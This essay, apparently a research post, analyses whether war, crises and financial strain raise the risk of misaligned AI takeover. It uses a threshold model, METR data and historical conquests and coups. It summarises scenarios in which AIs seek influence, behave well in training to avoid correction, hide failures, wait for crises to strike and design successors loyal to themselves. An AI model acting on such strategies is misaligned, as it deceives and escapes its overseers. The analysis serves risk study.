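According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Their view that it would succeed depends on the AI being far ahead of people in the abilities that matter for takeover. Being far ahead in AI research might not be enough. An AI could be a brilliant programmer and still have to wait for laboratory experiments, factories and shipments, and a society in good order could use that time to find out what it was doing.

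The gap also has to open before people can respond. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AIs before superintelligence arrived. The guess has no model behind it, but if it is even roughly right, the state of the world during those years matters a great deal, because people would have to do the research, catch the early incidents and act on them.

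The view would also be wrong if some very capable AIs were reliably on our side, or if security measures held even against a superhuman system. Yudkowsky expects rival superintelligences to make a deal that excludes people, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. He assumes that nobody knows how to align any of them. If one of them were aligned, it would represent people in the deal.

If none of these things is true, preparing for other disasters looks almost pointless. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, comes close to saying so in an essay for the collection *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. Krueger (2026) thinks human extinction could be more likely than not, and writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." This is true, but resilience could still affect whether humanity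 goes extinct. Krueger favors an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and allows that other measures may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. Governments at war or struggling to feed their citizens would find it much harder to agree on such a ban and enforce it.

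## The view that strain acts through the people who build and govern AI

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would win in any world, the state of the world could still affect whether anyone builds one, how soon and how carefully. A government that fears losing a war may press its AI companies to skip safety tests, while a government whose economy has collapsed may be unable to pay for the computers. On this view, strain matters mostly in the years before any takeover attempt, because it changes what developers and officials decide.

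Toby Ord splits the risk from AI into two parts in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), a podcast interview. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future:

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

Strain could change either number. If an arms race raised the second to 25%, the total risk would rise from 10% to 12.5%. If an economic collapse cut the first to 40%, the total would fall to 8%. A crisis that did both would leave the total at 10%, because the two effects would cancel out.

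### Ord's estimate for great-power war

Ord asks how much existential risk would remain over the next century if we could press a button that ruled out war between the great powers. His guess is that the button would remove about a tenth of it. He puts the total at one in six, so the reduction is

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

His two reasons are that countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Both apply even if no war breaks out, and he attributes the risk to the current threat of war as well as to the fighting. By comparison, he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so someone who eases tension between America and China may do more to reduce existential risk than someone who tracks asteroids.

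Ord based the estimate on judgement, without a model, and doesn't say how much of it involves AI. AI makes up roughly 60% of his total risk, so if peace lowered every risk by the same proportion, it would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Risk factors also overlap, so their contributions don't simply add up. For example, climate change does some of its harm by worsening international tension, and the button would already have removed part of that harm.

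Ord is sceptical of stories in which two rare disasters happen together. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. He thinks more ordinary strain could matter more. The stress that a middling amount of climate change puts on governments and international institutions might raise the largest risks, such as AI, by about a tenth. With his figure for AI, that would add one percentage point, or a hundred times the chance of the double disaster. He offers this only as a sketch, and it is at the top of his range for climate change as a risk factor, which runs from 0.1% to 1%. (He adds that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change matters much more than he does, largely through indirect effects like these.)

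One advantage of the view that strain acts through people is that it depends less on timing. A famine would help a misaligned AI win only if it coincided with a takeover attempt, but a tense decade could affect every decision developers and governments make during it.

### From disaster to an AI race

In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes how other disasters could lead to dangerous AI. He expects that most catastrophes, even a nuclear war, would leave survivors but cause mass dislocation, making further war more likely. War leads governments to spend heavily on new technology and take risks to get it first, and it makes them too hostile to cooperate. Countries could then race to build whatever artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with at least human-level abilities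 in all areas) they can get to work, with little thought for its safety.

Tomasik's evidence for the last step is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed over 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France built their bombs during the Cold War. India's programme followed conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India. This is good evidence that conflict speeds up weapons programmes, but it applies less well to AI, because companies have commercial reasons to build AI, whereas hardly anyone would have built an atomic bomb in a peaceful world. Tomasik expected governments to build AGI or at least control the project, because he thought the military would not let anyone else do so.

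Companies can also race without a war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord describes how Microsoft tried to take search customers from Google in 2023 with a system he calls powerful but badly misaligned. The system threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Google responded to Microsoft by merging its two AI labs and putting ever larger models straight into products. If companies already hurry this much in peacetime, war would speed them up less than the nuclear comparison suggests. War could still remove whatever restraint is left, since a government that wants AI weapons has little reason to slow down the companies that make them.

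The claim that dislocation leads to war is weaker. Tomasik says disasters in general seem likely to raise the risk of war, but he leaves it to others to work out which ones would. COVID-19 killed perhaps 25 million people and left many countries more divided, but the great powers did not go to war over it.

In 2015 Tomasik added a note that he no longer supported work to reduce existential risks other than AI. Some disasters, such as an engineered disease, might kill everyone, and he thought this would prevent humans from spreading suffering into space. Few people will share that judgement, but it is about which outcomes are good, so it doesn't affect his argument about what causes an AI race.

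80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* argues that tension between great powers, even without a war, could lead countries to neglect safety so that they can develop technology faster. It puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and adds that AI could help cause one, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI may decide to attack before that happens.

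### How AI adds to the tension

AI that is far from superhuman can still make governments more suspicious of one another. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) maps how existing and near-term AI could raise existential risk. In its diagram, arrows lead from AI, through its effects on society, to six sources of existential risk: unaligned AGI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters and a permanent repressive regime.

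| What AI affects | What happens | Where the arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An AI arms race, or a great-power war | Unaligned AGI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, and resources diverted from other dangers |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks get easier, and states trust each other less | Relations between states |
| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and fights over regulation | Worse political decisions |
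| Relations between states and citizens | Mass surveillance | A permanent repressive regime |
| Social media | Polarisation and false information | Worse political decisions, biological threats and environmental damage |

Two arrows also go directly from AI to sources of risk, because people could use AI to design pathogens and because training it takes a lot of energy. Diverted resources and worse political decisions are general risk factors, which make every danger harder to deal with. The only arrow to unaligned AGI comes from relations between states. Governments in an arms race have reason to cut corners on safety, and if they keep doing so until someone builds an AGI, it may be badly misaligned.

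Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, which marks each effect with an arrow, shows tension between states affecting five of the six sources of risk and surveillance affecting only one. They conclude that relations between states deserve particular attention, but call such readings of the diagram speculative at best. They are right to be cautious, because the number of arrows doesn't show how much each effect matters. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten and from climate change at one in a thousand, so one arrow to unaligned AI could matter more than many to climate change.

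The diagram runs in one direction, from today's AI to catastrophe. If Tomasik is right that conflict speeds up AI, it should also have an arrow from relations between states back to AI. Better AI would then make governments more afraid of each other, and they would respond by building better AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so the diagram doesn't include ways AI might help governments cooperate.

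### Strain as a brake

Tomasik also suggests that a severe catastrophe might depress the economy and slow technology, including AI, which could give people more time to think about the risks. But he points out that faster progress can bring wisdom sooner and make new technology easier to monitor. A richer society also has more people free to think about such questions, and less hostility between groups. He calls it "very unclear" whether the net effect would be good or bad.

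A five-year delay would help only if it led to better safety research or better rules, because it would hardly change the chance that someone builds a superhuman AI this century. A depression could easily prevent both. A company that is short of money can cut its safety team along with its computing budget, and a government with millions of newly unemployed people may have no time for AI policy.

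Disaster might also unite rivals. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, which Tomasik cites, two hostile groups of campers cooperated when they had to solve a shared problem. He suggests countries might similarly learn to cooperate on climate change and then apply the lesson to AI, but he calls this extremely speculative.

COVID-19 was a fairly good test of whether a common threat unites people, and the results were discouraging. Before the pandemic, Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. He saw some unity at first, but people soon divided along the usual national and political lines. He concludes that a common threat brings a few months of unity, which people need to use well. That might be long enough to sign an agreement that diplomats had already drafted, but governments would have to enforce an agreement on AI for decades. The founding of the United Nations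 after the Second World War is a better example of lasting cooperation, though Tomasik thinks that wars usually lead to more wars.

### The fall in AI shares

The large financial shock that hit the AI industry in autumn 2026 is a partial test of whether strain slows AI. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled at the end of October that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips, although investors doubted that the spending could last.

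In the American midterm elections on 3 November, voters backed limits on data centres. Two days later the S&P 500 index fell 4.4%, as Stanciuc reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributes the fall to fears that the data-centre boom would end early. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also points to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. It cites an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new data-centre capacity they expect America to add in 2028.

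Later in the month the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in value. Yet Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that losses for AI's investors need not harm AI itself. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

None of this shows that AI development has slowed. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the UBS estimate concerns buildings due in two years. Even that slowdown may be partial. According to a Chinese financial report, 金融界's *中期选举撕开AI交易“深渊”* (2026), the governor-elect of Texas said that companies could finish every data centre that already had a permit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found in the same month that AI progress was speeding up. But their estimate and Nvidia's revenue both describe work that companies had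 largely paid for before the crash, so they can't show how the crash will affect development in 2027 or 2028. These figures also don't measure safety work.

Croucher also describes how the giant American cloud providers, which used to pay for AI out of their profits, now increasingly borrow, and this makes a real slowdown easier to imagine. The European Central Bank found that free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investments, turned negative for most of them in 2026. A company that builds with its own profits can ignore a falling share price for quite a while, but one that borrows has to stop building when lenders stop lending. Some lenders were already nervous in early November, when Reuters reported that insurance against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had reached a record price.

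However, the crash is an odd example of strain, because voters who limit data centres can still respond to a threat. If they are worried about AI, the limits are a response to it. So the events of autumn 2026 are some evidence of how the AI industry might react to a shortage of money, but little evidence of how it would behave in a society that had stopped working properly.

### Trade controls and treaties

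Tension between countries can also slow AI directly. In October 2022, as Ord recounts, the American government restricted exports of chip technology to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and delay a Chinese industry that could make them. If such controls work, they slow one side. They may also convince that side's leaders that they are in a race. 80,000 Hours cites the controls as evidence of tension over AI. The effect on safety could go either way, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, but its rival has more reason to take risks.

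Countries have a mixed record of cooperating when tensions are high. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after Russia invaded Ukraine. But in November 2023, while the war in Ukraine continued, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

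Signing a declaration requires little of a government, so the failed talks are probably better evidence of what happens when safety requires a sacrifice. Even a binding treaty may not be enough. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and went on developing biological weapons for decades, because its leaders wanted a military advantage. A government that secretly broke an AI treaty would have the same motive, and the result might be less safe than having no treaty, since the government's rivals would have relaxed.

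### Which kinds of strain speed AI up

Rivalry and the threat of war seem to be the forms of strain most likely to speed up AI development, because they give governments a reason to fund it and tolerate its dangers. A harvest failure far from any AI company would probably have little effect on the pace of development unless it led to a war or distracted the governments that regulate AI.

The effect of an actual war depends on whether it reaches the industry that AI needs. America built its atomic bomb beyond the reach of enemy bombers, while Germany, whose factories were being bombed, never finished its own. A war between America and China might well begin over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Years of preparing for war could speed up AI development on both sides, and the fighting could then destroy the chip factories that both depend on.

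A financial collapse would probably slow AI development, at least while private lenders fund much of it. But a government that believed it was in a race might take over the funding. Development would then continue under military control and probably in greater secrecy, so it might slow only slightly and lose much of its outside scrutiny.

Losing all industry would slow AI the most. A world without reliable electricity or chip factories could hardly train new AIs and would struggle to run existing ones. Tomasik thinks survivors would probably rebuild eventually, and he quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that humanity could regain its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years. He is less confident that democracy would return, because military conflict forces societies to develop technology but not to hold elections. The survivors' descendants might therefore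 have far longer to prepare for AI, but a worse government might be in charge of building it.

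## How strong the AI is relative to society

People who disagree about whether strain makes misaligned AI more dangerous often have AIs of different strength in mind. Bales worries about systems that would lose to society as it now stands, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect one that would win easily. If AI keeps improving, it may pass through a stage when it could beat a weakened society but not a healthy one. Strain matters most during that stage, so how much it adds to the overall danger depends heavily on how long the stage lasts.

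### A threshold model

The following model is only an illustration, with mostly invented numbers. Suppose society has some capacity to resist a takeover, $R$, and the AI has some capability for takeover, $A$, on the same scale. Takeover becomes possible when $A$ exceeds $R$. If capability starts at $A_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, this happens after

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{R}{A_0}$$

If strain removes a share $s$ of society's resistance, the AI only has to reach $(1-s)R$. The crossing then comes earlier by

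$$d \log_2 \frac{R}{A_0} - d \log_2 \frac{(1-s)R}{A_0} = d \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If the AI starts with a tenth of the capability it needs, takeover becomes possible after this many months:

| Capability doubles every | No strain | 20% of resistance lost | 50% of resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12.0 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 24 months | 79.7 | 72.0 | 55.7 |

With the short doubling time, a 20% loss brings the date forward by about 1.2 months and a 50% loss by 3.6 months. With the long doubling time, the same losses bring it forward by about 7.7 and 24 months. The formula doesn't depend on the starting point, so a given loss brings the date forward by the same amount whether the AI is far behind or nearly ready.

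An earlier date matters only if people would have used the lost time. Suppose that in each month before the crossing, developers have a 5% chance of finding the AI's misalignment and fixing it for good. With the 3.6-month doubling time, the chance that they fail is 54% in a healthy society and 57% after a 20% loss of resistance. With the 24-month doubling time, those chances are 1.7% and 2.5%. So when AI improves fast, strain takes away much less time but adds more percentage points to the risk, because the risk is much higher to begin with.

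A crisis might also make developers worse at fixing the AI. If it cut their monthly chance of fixing it from 5% to 4%, the 57% would rise to 64%, a bigger change than the loss of resistance caused. But a financial crash that delayed AI progress by two months would more than offset a 20% loss of resistance at the faster pace.

If AI capability levels off, strain can decide whether takeover ever becomes possible. Suppose an AI's strength levels off at 90, when society's normal resistance is 100. The AI can't take over a healthy society, but it could during any crisis that cuts resistance by more than a tenth. This danger lasts as long as the AI stays in use. If such crises come at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 95%. People would also have those thirty years to prepare. If they raised normal resistance to 120, takeover would become possible only in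 a crisis that cut resistance by more than a quarter.

This is the one case in the model where strain is necessary for takeover. It requires capability to stop in a fairly narrow range, since an AI that levels off at 30 could take over only if society had lost 70% of its resistance, and one that reaches 150 could take over even if society had lost none.

Resistance might also grow along with AI, for instance because people use AI to repair insecure software and to watch other AIs. If resistance doubles every $r$ months, the AI gains on it as if its own doubling time were

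$$\frac{1}{1/d - 1/r}$$

With $d = 3.6$ and $r = 4$, this comes to 36 months. A 20% loss of resistance would then bring takeover forward by almost a year, even if the AI improved no faster. Strain therefore matters a great deal in a close race between attack and defence, but little when the AI is pulling away.

### What doubles every 3.6 months

The shorter doubling time comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is the doubling time of a model's time horizon, the length of task the model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the newest models could finish tasks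 that take a person about a working week, on a new task set that includes much longer tasks.

Despite those gains, the length of the software tasks an AI can complete is a poor measure of its power over a society. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each is self-contained, with a clear test of success. An AI trying to take over a country would have to deal with people who react to what it does, and it might not find out for months whether a step had worked. Time horizons also vary between fields. In the same January article, METR put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and gave one Claude model a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

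Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment, which an AI plotting a takeover would need to decide whom to trust and when to act. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, since METR rated the newest designs "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

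The AI would also need to be reliable. A plan with ten steps, each of which works half the time, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and a failed step might expose the AI. If each step works 98% of the time, the same plan succeeds about 82% of the time. METR doesn't publish time horizons for success rates that high because it would need far more tasks to measure them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure how far performance on METR's tasks overstates performance on real work by comparing estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If capability for takeover were consistently 33 times lower than METR's measurements, AI would become capable of takeover about 18 months later than those measurements suggest. Naam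 thinks the gap is widening. If so, real-world ability also takes longer than 3.6 months to double.

Even on METR's own tasks, the growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The reanalysis also found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the threshold model, an error that large moves the crossing by 4.3 months, more than halving society's resistance would.

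A deeper problem is that capability has no proper unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure goes up by equal amounts for equal improvements, as a thermometer does for equal rises in temperature. Power would double every 7.2 months if it grew with the square root of the time horizon, but every 1.8 months if it grew with the square. Resistance has no unit either, so a "20% loss" is a convenient way to compare cases, but nobody could measure it in a real country.

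The pace of AI progress could also change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of the speedup at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that the acceleration it has measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not be general. But if capability for takeover came to double every 1.8 months, a 20% loss of society's resistance would make takeover possible less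 than three weeks sooner.

### When Christiano expects the failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) makes something close to the threshold argument in words. The essay begins with a world that uses machine learning for almost everything. The systems are very good at pursuing measurable targets, such as profits or reported crime, but the results gradually diverge from what people want. For example, an AI system for law enforcement might reduce complaints by hiding its failures. People do get richer for a while and can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.

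Some of these systems also seek influence. Training doesn't remove them, because they have good reason to perform well in training, and afterwards they make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly; an automated company might run off with its customers' money, for instance. But precautions may be expensive, so people may put them off until they get a clear warning. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning.

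In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Systems that seek influence then have less reason to behave as intended. He writes that an unrecoverable catastrophe "would probably occur during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

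His two reasons are that such a period would be the first moment at which people couldn't recover, and that it would produce shocks that could start the failures. A few automated systems would meet conditions unlike those in their training and go wrong, which would make conditions even less familiar for the rest. Frightened people would also make mistakes.

His point about the first moment holds only if AI improves slowly compared with how often crises come. Suppose that a crisis starts at random about once a year, lasts two months and removes 20% of society's resistance. With a 24-month doubling time, an AI gets an early crossing if a crisis overlaps with the last 7.7 months before it would have crossed anyway. The crisis must therefore start within a stretch of 9.7 months, and the chance of that is

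$$1 - e^{-9.7/12} \approx 55\%$$

With a 3.6-month doubling time, the chance that a crisis lets the AI overcome society's resistance early is only about 23%, because the AI usually becomes strong enough to overcome even a healthy society before another crisis arrives. Severe crises are rarer, and one that came once a decade and lasted six months would let the AI succeed early only 11% of the time at the slower pace and 6% at the faster one.

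Christiano's claim that catastrophe would probably come during a vulnerable period holds only if progress is fairly slow or "vulnerable" is defined broadly. His other reason depends less on speed, since a shock could set off failures in automated systems however fast they are improving. He also wrote, in 2019, that if AI advances fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype he set out to correct, in which a powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly overcomes everyone else. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and continues, it gives some reason to expect the catastrophe in ordinary times.

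Christiano also describes a quieter takeover, in which police forces, bureaucracies and armies become so automated that their leaders have authority in name only. Military commanders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They could panic and try to respond, but they would have to rely on the same automated systems.

### A solution or a stopgap

In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it could mislead readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. He had the impression from a Vox article that its writer had already read the essay this way. Shulman thought the AIs would end up with military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

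Christiano agreed that robot armies mattered, but expected people to lose before AI reached that level. He thought failure would come soon after it became possible, and that there are "easier ways to fail than to win a clean war." He was wary of stressing these easier ways because doing so makes unity and stability "seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". Shulman accepted that a rogue AI could act earlier because humanity isn't united, but he still wanted readers to understand that the AI would end up controlling the means of force.

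In the threshold model, unity only delays takeover if AI capability keeps growing, but can prevent it if capability levels off in time. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, repairing a 20% loss of resistance delays takeover by about five weeks. If capability stops just short of normal resistance, the same repair prevents takeover for as long as it lasts. METR's figures show no sign of levelling off, which supports Christiano's view so far, but there could still be a limit on the abilities that matter most for takeover.

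A stopgap can be very valuable if a better solution is coming. Christiano's median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and people who expect that should value extra time highly. Someone who thinks a solution is decades away has less reason to care about five extra weeks.

Christiano told another commenter that he wanted to show what failure looks like in something close to business as usual. Readers could then distinguish doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about factors, such as war, that would make it worse. So he treats war as a risk factor, not a precondition, even though he expects the final breakdown to come during a war or something like it.

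Shulman also imagined a world in which AIs take over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army remain under human control. Describing society's resistance with a single number misses this possibility. AIs might take over the most strained country first, and the rest of the world would then face an AI with a country's resources, but would also have been warned.

### How the published scenarios begin

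The scenarios below all end with AI in control, but they start from quite different worlds. (Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 is missing because no AI takes over in it.)

| Scenario | The world at the start | Strain |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's sudden breakdown | Growing richer, and dependent on automated systems | Assumed: a war, disaster or cyberattack starts the failures |
| Christiano's quiet takeover | The same, with heavily automated police, bureaucracies and armies | Absent |
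| *AI 2027* | An economic boom, and a race between America and China | Mostly absent, though rivalry hurries both governments |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | Much like the present | Caused by the AI, which releases a virus |
| Bales's polycrisis | Power spread among many governments and companies | Caused by AI, before any takeover attempt |

Only the sudden breakdown scenario relies on a crisis that could be unrelated to AI. This is weak evidence about the real odds, because each author chose a starting point to suit an argument. Bales wanted to show what could happen in a badly weakened world, while Christiano wanted to avoid assuming one.

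More of these scenarios involve dependence on AI than involve strain. In both of Christiano's scenarios, in *AI 2027*, and in at least one version of Bales's, people have handed over a great deal of control before any AI tries to take the rest. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, again starts with a world full of AI systems, which think fast and know their fields so well that people struggle to understand what is going on.

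*AI 2027* also complicates the idea that failure comes soon after it becomes possible. Agent-5 puts off its coup because its position keeps improving, and a crisis would be of little use to an AI that can safely wait until it is almost sure to win.

Some AIs would lose their chance by waiting. Developers replace their models often, and a misaligned model may have no way to make its successor share its goals. Agent-4 avoids this problem in the scenario by designing Agent-5 to serve it. A model that couldn't do the same might prefer a risky attempt to take power over no attempt at all, and a war or a long blackout during its months in service could be its best chance.

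## What conquests and coups show about weakened societies

Conquerors and coup plotters have often had to judge whether a crisis was a good time to strike, as a misaligned AI might. If small groups had only ever seized power from societies in crisis, that would somewhat support the view that strain is necessary for a takeover. If they have also succeeded in stable societies, but less often, strain looks more like a risk factor.

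### Peru and Mexico

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. Smallpox had arrived before him, spreading overland from Spanish settlers in Panama and Colombia. Around 1526 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac, most of his court and then his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's surviving sons fought a civil war for the throne, and Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

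Pizarro promised he came in peace, with gifts and useful information. When Atahualpa agreed to meet him, the Spaniards opened fire on the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. The rest of Atahualpa's forces in the area backed away, probably because the weapons were new to them and an attack might have gotten the emperor killed. For months Pizarro gave the Incas orders through his prisoner. He then murdered Atahualpa and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco.

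Holding the empire took much longer. The Spaniards ruled through puppets, one of whom, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought one another, and they didn't fully control the region until 1572.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire was not suffering from an epidemic or a civil war when he arrived, but many of its subjects and neighbours hated it, and some of them joined him. He took the emperor hostage, but in 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Smallpox then spread through the country and killed people on both sides. When Cortés attacked the city again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

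### Kokotajlo's argument and the disease objection

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses these conquests to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks they won because their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', though not much better. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand men and without help from plague or civil war.

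Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas, citing an estimate that smallpox killed 60–90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that this matters less than it seems. If a small force can beat a society 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90% of that society's strength, it has still beaten the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size.

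Barnett answered that a society which loses 90% of its people doesn't become a smaller copy of itself, because its chain of command is in ruins. This seems right, and it matters for the threshold model too, since a society's resistance could fall much further than its population. But Kokotajlo doubts the figure. He recalls that the death toll by the time of the conquest was nearer half, roughly comparable to the Black Death in Europe, and he predicts that few small bands of outsiders took over European states after that. (He hadn't checked.)

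For a while he accepted part of the criticism and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this limit after reading three histories of the conquests, and later said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

Mexico gives him some support, because Cortés took the emperor hostage and gained his own most important allies before smallpox arrived. But Cortés had also lost the capital by then, and he retook it only after the epidemic. Mexico therefore shows that an attacker can get surprisingly far against a society in its ordinary condition, but it doesn't show that Cortés would have won without the epidemic. The resentment that brought him allies was part of that ordinary condition, so it doesn't count as strain.

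Another commenter quotes a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. He thinks horses, steel and disciplined formations would each probably have been enough for victory. If he is right, the Spaniards might have beaten even a healthy Inca empire, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat a healthy world. The conquests would then be poor evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that a modest advantage is enough.

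### Why the empires fell first

The Spaniards did much worse against smaller societies further north than against the Aztec and Inca empires. Hämäläinen (2022) argues in *Indigenous Continent* that these societies could defy Spain because they were decentralised, egalitarian and held together by kinship, so an invader had no emperor to capture and no tribute system to take over. In the late sixteenth century Spain still had no significant settlements among them.

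Hämäläinen also counts the Maya among the empires that fell easily, but they lived in many separate states, the last of which held out until 1697. Their history fits his theory better than his own description of them does. *Contest or Conquest*, ZNetwork's review of the book, argues that he exaggerates Native strength and settler weakness. It notes that by 1900 settlers and their descendants outnumbered Indigenous people by 320 to one in what is now the contiguous United States. Dispersed power delayed conquest there for centuries but didn't prevent it. Spain may also have tried less hard in places without rich cities to plunder.

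Even so, the contrast suggests that a society can be easy to seize without being under strain. Pizarro could use the Inca chain of command because people still obeyed it. Bales makes a similar point about concentrated power and AI. The civil war also helped Pizarro by leaving Incas who were willing to work with Atahualpa's enemies.

### Recessions and coups

Coups provide a much larger sample than conquests. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, analysed 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that coups were more likely in poorer countries and that one coup made further coups more likely, which they called the coup trap. The Globalist, citing a classic study of such traps, reports that each doubling of income per person reduced the chance of a successful coup by 40–70%, depending on the region.

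Later research links coup attempts more to downturns than to poverty. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* found that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47%, while income level had only a weak effect. A country with a 4% chance of a coup attempt in a normal year would have about a 6% chance in the year after a recession.

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They estimated over three million statistical models, each with a different combination of causes, to find those that consistently raised or lowered the risk of a coup almost regardless of what else a model included. Slow growth and signs of instability, such as strikes and government crises, passed this test, but income and democracy did not. The data include 465 coups,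 about half of them successful, and the analysis counts failed and successful coups alike. The results therefore show when plotters are likely to try, not when they are likely to succeed. A recession might bring more attempts without making each one more likely to succeed.

These figures fit the view that strain aggravates the danger much better than the view that strain is necessary for it. Suppose recessions come one year in four and raise the chance of a coup attempt by 47%. About two-thirds of attempts would then happen without a preceding recession. Even if recessions caused the whole increase, eliminating them would prevent only about a tenth of all attempts.

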